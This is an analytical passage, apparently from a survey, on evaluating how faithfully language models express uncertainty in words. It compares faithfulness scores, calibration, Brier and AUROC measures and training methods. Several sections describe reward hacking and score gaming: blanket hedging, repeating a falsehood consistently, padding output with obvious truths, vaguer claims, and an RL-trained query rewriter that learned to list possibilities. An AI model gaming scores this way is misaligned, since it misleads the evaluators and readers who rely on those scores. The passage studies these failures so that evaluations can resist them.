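Most evaluations will use a simulated reader because people are slow and expensive. In the study by Band and colleagues, human readers inferred how confident the final model's passages were, and their ratings correlated at 0.89 with one another but only 0.63 with those of Claude, the simulated reader. The researchers had tested 117 workers, kept the best 15, and later dropped five whose readings no longer agreed well with Claude's. They also told the workers to interpret the passages literally, and many passages contained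 percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Less careful readers, interpreting phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps", would probably agree with the simulated reader even less.

A simulated reader's own knowledge can also affect its forecast, as happened with the listener in LACIE before the researchers removed the answers. The forecast will then underestimate how badly a wrong answer misleads people who don't know better. If the simulated reader starts afresh with each passage, its forecasts also can't reflect the trust people lose after a run of confident errors, as the people playing with Marvin did. An evaluator can at least check a sample of the simulated reader's forecasts against those of people from the intended audience, using passages that express uncertainty in words instead of percentages.

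## Scoring the hedge against the model's own confidence

An evaluator can judge a hedge, regardless of how readers interpret it, by comparing it with how confident the model was. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a score that does this without an answer key.

### Decisiveness, confidence and faithfulness

The score uses two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim. One is decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on its wording. A judge model estimates decisiveness, and might give "Chicago hosted the games" 1.0 and "I think Chicago hosted the games" 0.6.

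Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer. To measure it, the evaluator asks the model the same question k more times, and the judge checks which of the new answers contradict the claim. Yona and colleagues used k = 20.

confidence = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict the claim) / k

For an answer with n claims, faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two numbers:

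faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a biography contains the sentences "She was a chemist. She was probably born in Lyon and may have studied law." The table gives possible values for these three claims.

| Claim | Decisiveness | New answers that contradict it | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probably born in Lyon | 0.7 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
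| May have studied law | 0.4 | 4 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.8. "Probably" overstates the model's confidence that she was born in Lyon, and "may" understates its confidence about law. The score would be the same whether she was born in Lyon or Grenoble.

The formula works best for short answers with a single claim, which is where Yona and colleagues tested it. But a new biography may leave out the claim about law altogether. If four of the 20 new biographies contradict the claim and the other 16 omit it, the formula still gives a confidence of 0.8. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead has the judge decide whether each new answer supports the claim, and counts "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "not applicable" as 0.5. The same 20 biographies would then give a confidence between 0 and 0.4, depending on how the judge treats the omissions.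 "May have studied law", which is too cautious for a confidence of 0.8, would then be either accurate or too strong.

Judges measure confidence more reliably than decisiveness. In the 2024 study, the judge's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels on 100 examples. Liu and colleagues later checked decisiveness scores for 300 answers against human ratings of the hedging phrases. The correlation was 0.21 for the 2024 method and 0.67 for their own.

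### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average of faithfulness favours models that rarely have low confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers without hedging, with a confidence of 0.95 in 90 of them and 0.15 in the other ten. Its average faithfulness is 0.87, even though it should have hedged all ten low-confidence answers.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten equal ranges of confidence, find the mean faithfulness in each range, and average those means. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. The model in the example has answers in only two ranges, which count equally, so its score falls to 0.55. A drawback is that a few unusual answers can move the score a lot, because a range with five answers counts as much as one with 500.

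A model that never hedges and has answers in every confidence range scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence and the ten ranges average 0.5. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, which is correct if the level is always 0 or 1. But a level drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.67, and always hedging at the midpoint would score 0.75. A score above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges depend on its confidence.

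The 2024 study tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of them hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompting the models to hedge uncertain answers barely changed most scores. The highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works. Even in that case, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

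Liu and colleagues found much the same with 16 models and ten datasets. The models averaged 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. Yona and colleagues (2026) give 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models. They also cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better, so the newest models may score higher than those in these two studies.

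### Hallucination as confident error

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues base a different goal on faithfulness. They want models to answer even when unsure, in wording that matches their confidence. They define a hallucination as a confident error, and they regard an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the reader can consider.

Their main reason is the cost of silence. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Both error rates are shares of all questions, including those the model declines. For 100 questions, the numbers are roughly these:

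| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model still gives | 36 | 5 |
| Answers it withholds | 39 | 20 |

Even this very cautious model gets 5 of its 41 answers (12%) wrong. Yona and colleagues calculate that keeping the loss of correct answers below 5% requires an AUROC of at least 0.95, far above the values they found in published work.

Suppose the model hedges those 59 answers instead of withholding them. The reader gets all 75 right answers, and 20 of the 25 wrong ones carry a warning. By the new definition, the hallucination rate falls from 25% to 5%. The hedge is also informative, because hedged answers are right 66% of the time, compared with 88% for unhedged ones.

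But all 25 false claims are still in the text, so the benefit depends on how readers respond to the hedges. Someone who disregards every hedged answer loses the same 39 right answers as before, and someone who doesn't notice the hedges is exposed to all 25 errors. Readers in the experiments with Marvin and the medical search engine did respond to hedges, which gives the proposal some support.

Yona and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is achievable. Unlike avoiding all errors, which requires a model's answers to match the world, it only requires the model's wording to match its own confidence, and the information for that is already inside the model.

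### Objections to the new goal

One of the three objections that Yona and colleagues answer is that the new goal could divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two goals are complementary, because more knowledge reduces errors and hedges mark the doubts that remain. This is reasonable as research advice, but it doesn't solve the problem for an evaluator. In the simulation, the hallucination rate fell by 20 percentage points although the model had learned nothing. A developer judged only on confident errors could therefore improve its score by adding hedges, which probably takes less effort than adding knowledge. An evaluator who adopts the definition should also report accuracy.

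Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. The reply is that the proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that a long answer can flag a single date or line of code without becoming tiresome. Restricting the proposal to factual questions does little to answer the objection, since the reward model Zhou and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers about capital cities when they opened with uncertainty. The point about flagging individual details is more convincing, because it leaves most of the text unhedged.

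The third objection is that models may contain a better signal of truth that researchers haven't yet learned to extract. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal could cover every obscure fact, and note that tools that look for such a signal have often failed on new kinds of questions. They welcome further work on these tools but prefer to use existing confidence signals.

A faithfulness score that compares a model's hedging with the consistency of its resampled answers can penalize the model for using better evidence about the truth. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" every time it is resampled, but a probe of its internal state shows that the answer is probably wrong. A hedge would help the reader, but it would lower the score because the resampled answers all agree.

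### A repeated falsehood gets full marks

The same problem arises without a probe, because the score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The next table assumes a decisiveness of 0.6 for "I think" and 1.0 for a flat statement.

| Answer | New answers that contradict it | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago hosted the games | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| I think St. Louis hosted the games | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
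| I think Chicago hosted the games | 8 of 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| St. Louis hosted the games | 8 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both false answers get full marks and both true ones lose marks. This is the intended result, because the score measures whether the wording matches the model's confidence. In Evans and colleagues' terms, it tests honesty rather than truthfulness. But it doesn't measure how much harm the answers would do, and someone who used it as a general measure of factuality would rank these four answers in the wrong order.

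Yona and colleagues acknowledge confident falsehoods that the model would repeat, which they call "honest mistakes", and say that only more knowledge can remove them. By their own definition these mistakes are still hallucinations, so the first answer in the table counts against the model, even though it gets full marks on their score. The definition and the score are compatible if the evaluator counts confident errors with an answer key, judges the hedges by faithfulness, and reports the two results separately.

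A single faithfulness score also creates a loophole like the one Evans and colleagues describe for tests of sincerity. A developer could raise the score without changing any hedges by training the model to give the same answer each time it is asked a question. If the model always did this and never hedged, every answer would have a faithfulness of 1, right or wrong. Averaging over confidence levels wouldn't prevent this if the evaluator skipped empty levels, because all the answers would be in the top level.

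### Whether repeated sampling measures belief

It is reasonable to say that a model is unsure if it gives conflicting answers to the same question, but less clear that it is sure if it always gives the same answer. A person might think there is a 30% chance that Chicago hosted the games and a smaller chance for every other city. If asked for her best guess 20 times, she will say Chicago every time, and the formula would put her confidence in Chicago at 1.0.

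Asking the same question repeatedly measures a speaker's confidence only if the speaker gives each answer in proportion to how likely they think it is. This is more plausible for language models than for people, because models choose words at random from a probability distribution. But Yona and colleagues note that later stages of training tend to concentrate a model on its most likely answers and make it more overconfident than the original version, which they suggest often gives the best picture of what the model knows. An evaluator who resamples the finished chatbot may therefore overestimate its confidence.

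The formula also ignores hedges in the new answers. A later "I think it was Chicago" counts as agreement with Chicago. If a model replied "possibly Chicago" all 21 times, the formula would give it a confidence of 1.0. If "possibly" has a decisiveness of 0.3, the model's faithfulness would be 0.3. The model would lose marks for excessive hedging, although its consistent use of "possibly" could equally be evidence of real doubt.

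The measured confidence also depends on how the answers are sampled. A higher temperature makes answers vary more, which lowers the measured confidence even though the model itself hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues generated the new answers with beam search, which looks for highly probable answers instead of drawing them at random, so their confidence scores may not be comparable with scores from random sampling.

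A model's consistency across resampled answers still helps to predict whether it is right. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task for semantic entropy, a related measure that groups resampled answers by meaning. But the safest interpretation of a faithful "I'm sure" is that the model would probably give the same answer again.

A model could get a high faithfulness score without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. The model's answers to such questions probably vary more, so the shortcut would often produce the right hedge. This may be good enough for readers on familiar kinds of questions, but the shortcut could fail on a rare name that the model answers questions about reliably.

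### Attempts to improve the score

*MetaFaith* improves the score with instructions alone. Liu and colleagues used a master prompt to have one language model write instructions inspired by human metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. These instructions encourage another model to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answer. The researchers report faithfulness gains of up to 61%. If that figure is relative, a score of 0.50 would rise to about 0.80. People judged the new answers better than the originals in 83% of comparisons.

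Ordinary prompting helped less. Liu and colleagues tried twelve strategies, including worked examples and step-by-step instructions, and the best raised a model's average score by about 0.08. Two methods for matching confidence to accuracy made faithfulness much worse, lowering scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17 with one method and 0.17–0.29 with the other.

Those drops are hard to interpret. If each answer makes one claim and the answers cover all ten confidence levels, even the worst possible hedging scores at least 0.2. Lower scores suggest that some levels had no answers or that many answers made several claims. The drops are still a reason to test faithfulness separately, because a method that improves the match between confidence and accuracy may not make the wording fit the confidence any better.

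Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge in four steps:

1. They sampled ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. They calculated the confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it.
3. They chose a matching phrase from a nine-level table, and had a second model work it into the answer.
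4. They trained the original model on the hedged answers.

The method needs no answer key, because the model's own answers determine the hedges. It raised cMFG substantially for all three models:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on one of the other sets.

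An answer can score well and still be unhelpful because of how its hedge is worded. The table assigns "impossible" to a confidence of 10% or less and "almost impossible" to 10–20%. About 54% of the trained 13B model's answers on PopQA used one of these two phrases. When the researchers asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. This only names someone who probably didn't direct the film. "I'm not sure, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would express similar doubt and still offer an answer.

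"Impossible" is also much too strong for a 5% chance, and it turns a weak guess into a firm denial. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem, because Eikema and colleagues checked only whether the reference answer appeared in the reply. By that test, "It is impossible that St. Louis hosted the games" would count as correct.

Eikema and colleagues also trained a version with different phrases, such as "maybe" and "good chance", and it scored 0.80. But they gave the judge matching examples, so each version was tested on roughly the same vocabulary it had learned. The result is good evidence that a model can learn an agreed vocabulary, but weaker evidence that ordinary readers would understand it. They acknowledge that their training doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

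### Scores that credit hedges on what the model gets wrong

Other researchers judge hedges by whether the model knows the right answer. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to express uncertainty in long answers. They split each answer into claims and used two main scores. Factual accuracy is the share of claims stated as certain that are true. Uncertain accuracy is the share of hedges that concern facts the model gets wrong when asked directly. For example, a model that says it isn't sure when someone was born gets credit for the hedge only if it answers a short question about the birth date incorrectly.

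Yang and colleagues created training data by rewriting false claims as expressions of uncertainty, then trained the model to prefer the resulting answers to ones that expressed uncertainty about true claims. On biographies by Mistral-7B, factual accuracy rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. The average number of false claims per biography fell from 27.9 to 6.5, and the number of true ones fell from 17.7 to 12.3. The trained model expressed uncertainty only 6.3 times per biography, so it must have dropped most of the false claims without replacing them with hedges.

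Many of these expressions are also closer to abstentions than to hedged claims. "I am not sure when she was born" warns the reader about a gap but contains no date that a grader could check or a reader could use, so it lacks the kind of hypothesis that Yona and colleagues want to preserve. People did find such warnings useful in moderation. They rated answers most helpful when the researchers set the target share of uncertain claims at 20%, and less helpful and less fluent at 60%.

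The same research group's later benchmark fixes the list of facts in advance, so models can't improve their scores by choosing easier ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, ask for an introduction to a person, company, film, disease or astronomical object that covers specified points. They also ask the model a short question about each point five times. A fact counts as known if at least one of the five answers is right, and as unknown if all five are wrong. The main overall score is

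expression accuracy = (known facts stated correctly + unknown facts marked uncertain) / all facts.

The next table compares this rule with faithfulness for three patterns of answers to the Olympics question.

| Five short answers | *UNCLE* gives credit for | Faithfulness favours |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis every time | St. Louis, stated as certain | A flat answer |
| Chicago every time | Any expression of uncertainty | A flat answer |
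| St. Louis once, four different wrong cities | St. Louis, stated as certain | A strong hedge |

*UNCLE* has the better rule for the second pattern, where an unhedged answer would mislead the reader. But it may require something the model can't do, since a model that always says Chicago may have no sign that it is wrong. *UNCLE* also treats uncertainty as all-or-nothing, so "possibly Chicago" and "I think Chicago" would earn the same credit. Faithfulness has the better rule for the third pattern, where the model is mostly guessing and the reader should know that.

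Yang and colleagues told ten models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, the models did so for between 0.8% and 6% of the facts they didn't know. Training on long answers raised this share from 1.1% to 40.7% for Llama 3 8B, but the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The model's expression accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%, because its gains on unknown facts barely exceeded its losses on known ones.

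## Blanket hedging and the defences against it

Training can make a model hedge facts it knows, as happened with Llama 3 8B in the *UNCLE* experiments. A scoring rule can also encourage this. Blanket hedging is the extreme case, in which a model hedges every claim equally, whatever its confidence.

### Four policies on the same 100 claims

Suppose a model could make 100 claims about a chemist, and it is 90% confident in 60 of them and 60% confident in the other 40. It is perfectly calibrated, so 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are true. The model could state all 100 claims without hedging, hedge all 100, hedge only the 40 doubtful ones, or leave those 40 out.

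The table shows how four rules score these policies. The first is factual precision with hedges ignored, and the second is a count of confident errors. The third, the half-error rule, gives 1 point for a true claim, −0.5 for a hedged false claim and −1 for an unhedged false claim. The fourth uses one of the point schemes that fit OpenAI's ranking: 1 for an unhedged true claim, 0.5 for a hedged true claim, 0 for silence, −0.5 for a hedged false claim and −2 for an unhedged false claim.

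| Policy | Precision, hedges ignored | Confident errors | Half-error rule | Points from the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert all | 78% | 22 | 56 | 34 |
| Hedge all | 78% | 0 | 67 | 28 |
| Hedge the 40 | 78% | 6 | 64 | 46 |
| Omit the 40 | 90% | 6 | 48 | 42 |

Omitting the doubtful claims gives the best precision, and the other three policies tie. Blanket hedging scores best on both the count of confident errors and the half-error rule. Hedging just the 40 doubtful claims tells a reader the most, but it scores best only on the points from the ranking. Under that policy, a reader who looks up every hedged claim would check 40 claims and find 16 of the 22 errors. If the model hedged everything, the same reader would have to check all 100.

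The last two columns differ because they score hedged true claims differently. Under the half-error rule, hedging the 60 confident claims gains half a point on each of the six false ones and loses nothing on the 54 true ones, so the total rises by 3. Under the other point values, hedging gains 9 points on the false claims and loses 27 on the true ones, so the total falls by 18.

Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. They acknowledge that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal", but a count of confident errors can't show whether a model hedges that way.

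### Why calibration error misses the problem

Blanket hedging can pass a calibration test. In the example, calibration error is zero whether the model assigns a probability of 78% to all 100 claims or 90% to the 60 and 60% to the other 40.

The Brier score does separate them. If the model says 78% throughout, the average penalty is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. If it says 90% and 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.1500. Splitting the score into three parts shows where the difference comes from. Let the claims with stated probability q_k make up a share w_k of the total, let o_k be the share of them that are true, and let o be the share of all claims that are true. Then

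Brier score = Σ w_k (q_k − o_k)² + o(1 − o) − Σ w_k (o_k − o)².

The first part measures miscalibration and is zero for both versions. The middle part depends only on how many claims are true and is 0.1716 for both. The last part measures discrimination. It is zero if every claim has the same stated probability, and 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216 if the model assigns probabilities of 90% and 60%. Discrimination therefore accounts for the whole gap between the two scores.

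Calibration error can rank blanket hedging above selective hedging when the evaluator converts words to probabilities. Suppose a flat claim counts as 100% and "probably" as 75%, the value in Kent's table. A model that puts "probably" on everything has a calibration error of 0.03. A model that puts it on the 40 doubtful claims and states the rest flatly has an error of 0.12, because its flat claims are true 90% of the time and its "probably" claims 60%. The selective model still has the better Brier score, at 0.165 compared with 0.1725 (lower is better).

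These gaps are small enough for chance to hide them. With 100 claims, the gap of 0.0216 is only about 1.7 times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation. With 400 claims, it would be about 3.5 times the standard error. An evaluator who relies on the Brier score to detect blanket hedging therefore needs several hundred claims.

### A constant hedge and the faithfulness score

Faithfulness is supposed to require hedges that follow the model's confidence, but its usual summary score, cMFG, also gives a uniform hedge a good result. Suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all its answers have the same decisiveness d. A share d of the answers have lower confidence than d, with an average gap of d/2. The remaining 1 − d have higher confidence, with an average gap of (1 − d)/2. So

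cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2.

A model that always asserts (decisiveness d = 1) scores 0.5, while the score peaks at 0.75 for a model that always hedges at d = 0.5. A model that starts every answer with "I think" scores 0.74 if that phrase has a decisiveness of 0.6.

The baseline of 0.5 that Yona and colleagues set in 2024 is correct for a model that always answers decisively. In their 2026 paper, they state more broadly that 0.5 corresponds to decisiveness that is independent of confidence. But a constant hedge is also independent of confidence, and it can score 0.75. No independent strategy can do better, because a model that varies its decisiveness at random gets the average of the scores for the levels it uses. So 0.75 is a better baseline than 0.5 for deciding whether a model's hedges carry information.

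Many published results look less impressive against that baseline. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, which is below it, and the largest model that Eikema and colleagues trained is only slightly above it, at 0.78 to 0.80. Liu and colleagues raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 with their metacognitive prompts, but switching from flat assertion to a constant hedge would add 0.25. These results don't show that the models hedged uniformly, and the trained model's wording ranged from near denial to flat assertion. But to rule out uniform hedging, an evaluator would need to see both the score and how decisiveness varies with confidence.

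The baseline also depends on which confidence levels a model uses. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) notes that cMFG fills empty confidence ranges with 0.5, so a perfectly faithful model whose confidence never falls below 0.6 scores well below 1. The paper replaces cMFG with a refined version, cMFG*. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses cMFG*. That paper says the metric weights each range by its width and that narrow confidence ranges are common in reasoning models.

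The next table uses the example of a model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The last column averages over only the range the model uses, as a correction for empty ranges is meant to do.

| Wording | Empty ranges filled with 0.5 | Used range only |
|---|---|---|
| Matches confidence exactly | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Constant decisiveness of 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Always flat | 0.62 | 0.80 |

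Leaving out the empty ranges gives the perfect model full marks, but it also raises the constant hedge's score to 0.90. An evaluator should therefore calculate the best constant score for each model's own answers and report how far the model's score exceeds it.

### Evidence from training

A score that favours blanket hedging in theory may not produce it in practice, because the model might never learn the strategy during training. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives some direct evidence from models that write long image descriptions. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-32B to write captions, then had it write eight for each of 10,000 images. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each caption with a reference caption, listed the differences and checked each against the image. The reward depended on the number and severity of the caption's errors.

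The researchers expected the model to avoid errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B", and they added two defences. They instructed the judge to treat a hedge as an error if the image clearly settles the matter, and to accept it if the image is ambiguous. They also multiplied the reward by

exp(−0.1 × excess hedges),

where the excess is the number of hedges beyond one for every 90 words. A caption of 270 words can have three hedges without penalty. With eight, it has five too many and keeps 61% of its reward. The researchers did not tune the value of 0.1.

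The researchers isolated the effect of the second defence by training one model with the penalty and one without. Hedging expressions made up 0.89% of the words with the penalty and 1.75% without it, or about two versus four hedges in a 250-word caption. The judge's rule applied in both runs, so that rule alone was apparently not enough to keep hedging at the lower rate. But this is a single comparison with no measure of how much the rate varies between training runs, and they didn't test the judge's rule separately. The two rates also don't show whether the model without the penalty hedged more than it had before training.

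The penalty had little effect on accuracy. Captions averaged 1.52 false claims and 0.80 missing facts with the penalty, and 1.60 and 0.76 in a run with the same settings but no penalty, which is probably the run used in the comparison. On a larger set of images, the model made more errors than Gemini's own captions did, and the gap was slightly larger with the penalty (0.68) than without it (0.52).

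The same experiments suggest that a model discouraged from hedging may omit claims instead. The researchers also trained models with one overall score from 0 to 10 for each caption, again telling the judge to penalize "strategic hedging". These models made fewer false claims but wrote much shorter captions that left out more facts. On a separate captioning benchmark, the average score fell from 69.5 before this training to 67.9 when the judge saw a reference caption and 65.8 when it didn't.

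*CoRe* (2026) describes a related case from search, in which a model was trained to rewrite queries for a video service. During a pilot, the model learned to add clauses that named several things the user might be looking for. The relevance model behind the reward gave slightly higher scores to queries with more matching keywords, so covering several possibilities raised the score. This is closer to listing candidate answers than to writing "probably", but it is still a hedging strategy that training produced without the designers intending it.

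### Charging for hedges on true claims

The simplest defence is to deduct some credit when a model hedges a true claim. In the 100-claim example, a small deduction fixes the half-error rule. If each hedged truth earns 0.9 instead of 1, the totals are 56 for asserting all the claims, 59.2 for hedging all of them, 61.6 for hedging only the 40, and 48 for omitting the 40. Selective hedging scores highest for any deduction between about 0.06 and 0.33. Below that range blanket hedging still wins, and above it asserting every claim does.

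The drawback is that a single deduction sets the same standard for every reader. With a deduction of 0.1, a model should hedge any claim to which it assigns less than an 83% probability of being true. A doctor might want a warning at 95%, while someone preparing for a quiz might not need one at 75%. The defence also depends on the grader detecting hedges in true claims as reliably as in false ones. A grader that checks for hedges only after finding an error would never apply the deduction.

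The deduction doesn't discourage warranted hedges. If another model is 60% confident in each of its 100 claims, hedging them all is the right policy and also scores highest, because 60% is well below the 83% threshold. An evaluator who sees only that a model hedged every claim can't tell this model from one that hedges to raise its score.

### Hedge quotas

A quota directly limits the number of hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, sets an allowance based on length. A quota is easy to enforce because a program can count words like "possibly" without knowing which claims are true. It also works when the rest of the reward has an unnoticed flaw.

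However, a quota punishes warranted doubt. Suppose a model writes 180 words about a little-known chemist and hedges ten claims, all of them uncertain. Under the formula above, it has eight hedges too many and keeps 45% of its reward. A biography of Marie Curie of the same length might need no hedges and would keep its full reward. The model can avoid the penalty by stating its doubtful claims flatly or leaving them out. In the 100-claim example, a limit of 20 hedges would force a model that makes all 100 claims to state 20 of the doubtful ones flatly. Confident errors would rise from 6 to 14, and the score under the points from the ranking would fall from 46 to 40.

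Quotas probably suit image captions better than biographies. A captioning model receives the image as input, so most visible details should be clear enough to state. When a model writes a biography of an obscure person from memory, hedging most of the claims may be justified.

Counting words is also an unreliable way to detect hedges. The list in *ClaimDiff-RL* includes "about", "around" and "appears", so "a book about birds" could count as a hedge. The list would miss an unusual phrase such as "one would guess", and *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that models may learn to hedge in ways it doesn't cover.

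An evaluator who copies the formula should also check whether the reward can be negative. In *ClaimDiff-RL* it cannot, so multiplying it by a number below 1 lowers it or leaves it at zero. In a scheme that allows negative totals, −10 multiplied by 0.61 becomes −6.1, so a model with a bad answer could improve its score by adding hedges. Subtracting a fixed amount for each excess hedge avoids this.

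### Reporting hedged and flat claims separately

An evaluator can also score hedged and flat claims separately. The next table shows, for each of the four policies, the share of hedged claims that are true and the share of flat claims that are true.

| Policy | Flat claims that are true | Hedged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Assert all | 78 of 100 | No hedged claims |
| Hedge all | No flat claims | 78 of 100 |
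| Hedge the 40 | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 |
| Omit the 40 | 54 of 60 | No hedged claims |

Blanket hedging is obvious here, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much of an error a hedged falsehood counts as. Readers can also apply their own standards. For example, someone who acts only on unhedged claims can see that 10% of those made by the selective model are false.

The report must include the counts as well as the percentages, because a model that hedged 99 claims and stated only its surest one flatly could have a flat accuracy of 100%. The method also needs a lot of data. With 40 hedged claims, the margin of error on an accuracy of 60% is about 15 percentage points either way, so the figures for a single biography would mean very little. Because the method produces several numbers, two models may have no clear ranking. Developers and buyers usually want a ranking, so someone will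 probably combine the figures anyway.

A score that combines several measures is more useful if the evaluator also publishes its parts. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a system in which one model answers with full confidence and two reviewers then revise the answer, partly by replacing unsupported claims with cautious wording. The overall hallucination score improved by 6.1% of its possible range. But 83.5% of that improvement came from a component called "Explicit Contextualization", while the density of factual claims, which they consider the component closest to unsupported content, stayed flat.

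Most of the measured gain came from how the system presented unsupported claims, though the total alone could have suggested that it had removed them. The gain was still meaningful. Three people checked the final answers to 93 prompts about invented events and findings, and the contextualization scores followed their judgements of whether an answer presented the invention as real. They judged that ten answers still did.

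### Measuring discrimination

A discrimination measure gives a single number that blanket hedging can't raise. In the 100-claim example, hedging only the 40 claims gives an AUROC of 0.71, while hedging everything or nothing gives 0.5, the same as chance.

However, AUROC does not measure how strong the hedges are. A model that said "almost certainly" for its 60% claims and "certainly" for its 90% claims would also get 0.71, although readers would trust both far too much. Evaluators therefore also need to check calibration. Nor does AUROC measure how much a model knows, since a model with few true claims can separate them from its false ones just as well as a model with many.

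Yona and colleagues recommend plotting how many right answers a model must give up to reach each error rate, and comparing methods at the same error rate, rather than relying on calibration error or AUROC as a summary. In the example, a reader who drops the selective model's hedged claims cuts the errors from 22 to 6 but loses 24 of the 78 true claims. With blanket hedging, the reader can only keep everything, including all 22 errors, or drop everything. The curve shows how many true claims are lost, but it needs a range of confidence levels to be informative, and a model that uses only "I think" and flat statements gives very few points to plot.

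A model that chooses its own claims can also raise its AUROC by padding its output with obvious truths. If the selective model adds 100 of them and states them without hedging, its AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.80, even though it is no better at separating the original 78 truths from the 22 falsehoods.

### Vaguer claims as another escape

All of these defences depend on detecting hedges, so a model can avoid them by making its claims less specific. For example, it can replace "She was probably born in Lyon" with "She was born in France", which has no hedge and is more likely to be true. Suppose the model in the example rewrites its 40 doubtful claims so broadly that all of them are true, and states all 100 claims without hedging. A hedge quota would not affect it. Its precision rises to 94%, with six confident errors, and it scores 88 under the half-error rule and 82 with the points from the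 ranking, far more than any of the four original policies.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed this kind of rewriting as a way to express uncertainty. Their method works in four steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question from a language model and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add similar ones, making a series of larger and larger sets.
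3. Have a language model write a claim that covers each set.
4. Use questions with known answers to decide how large the set must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

The last step uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that give guarantees about error rates. The guarantee applies on average to questions like those in the calibration data, so any particular answer can still be false. A model whose samples include Los Angeles, Chicago and New York might answer "a coastal city" when asked for the largest city in the United States. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, then a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine. Both answers were wrong, and the claim was correct only once it covered the whole of Ukraine.

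The method made a small Llama model more factual than GPT-4o on SimpleQA by making its answers less specific. SimpleQA's own grader would mark many of these answers as not attempted, so Jiang and colleagues changed the grading instructions to accept any relevant answer consistent with the reference. They also measured informativeness, based on how hard each claim would be to predict from the prompt. As the answers became broader, factuality rose and informativeness steadily fell. They present this as a trade-off, but the factuality score alone doesn't show the loss of informativeness.

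The same effect appears in biographies. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite individual claims at a requested level of confidence, and the biographies' FActScore rose after the rewriting. A rise in factual precision alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more, because it may just be claiming less.

A vaguer answer is often better than a hedged one. A reader who wants to know which country's archives to search can use "born in Ukraine", but can't safely use "possibly born in Kiev". The evaluator has to give some credit for the vaguer claim, but less than for the correct city. One option is to subtract points for low informativeness, but a claim can be hard to predict, and so count as informative, and still be useless to the reader. Someone also has to decide how much precision to give up for a given gain in accuracy.

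Telling models to be less specific may have little effect. In 2024, Yona and colleagues instructed models to give a coarser answer when unsure of the details. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on cMFG, no better than with an ordinary prompt.

### Fixing the questions in advance

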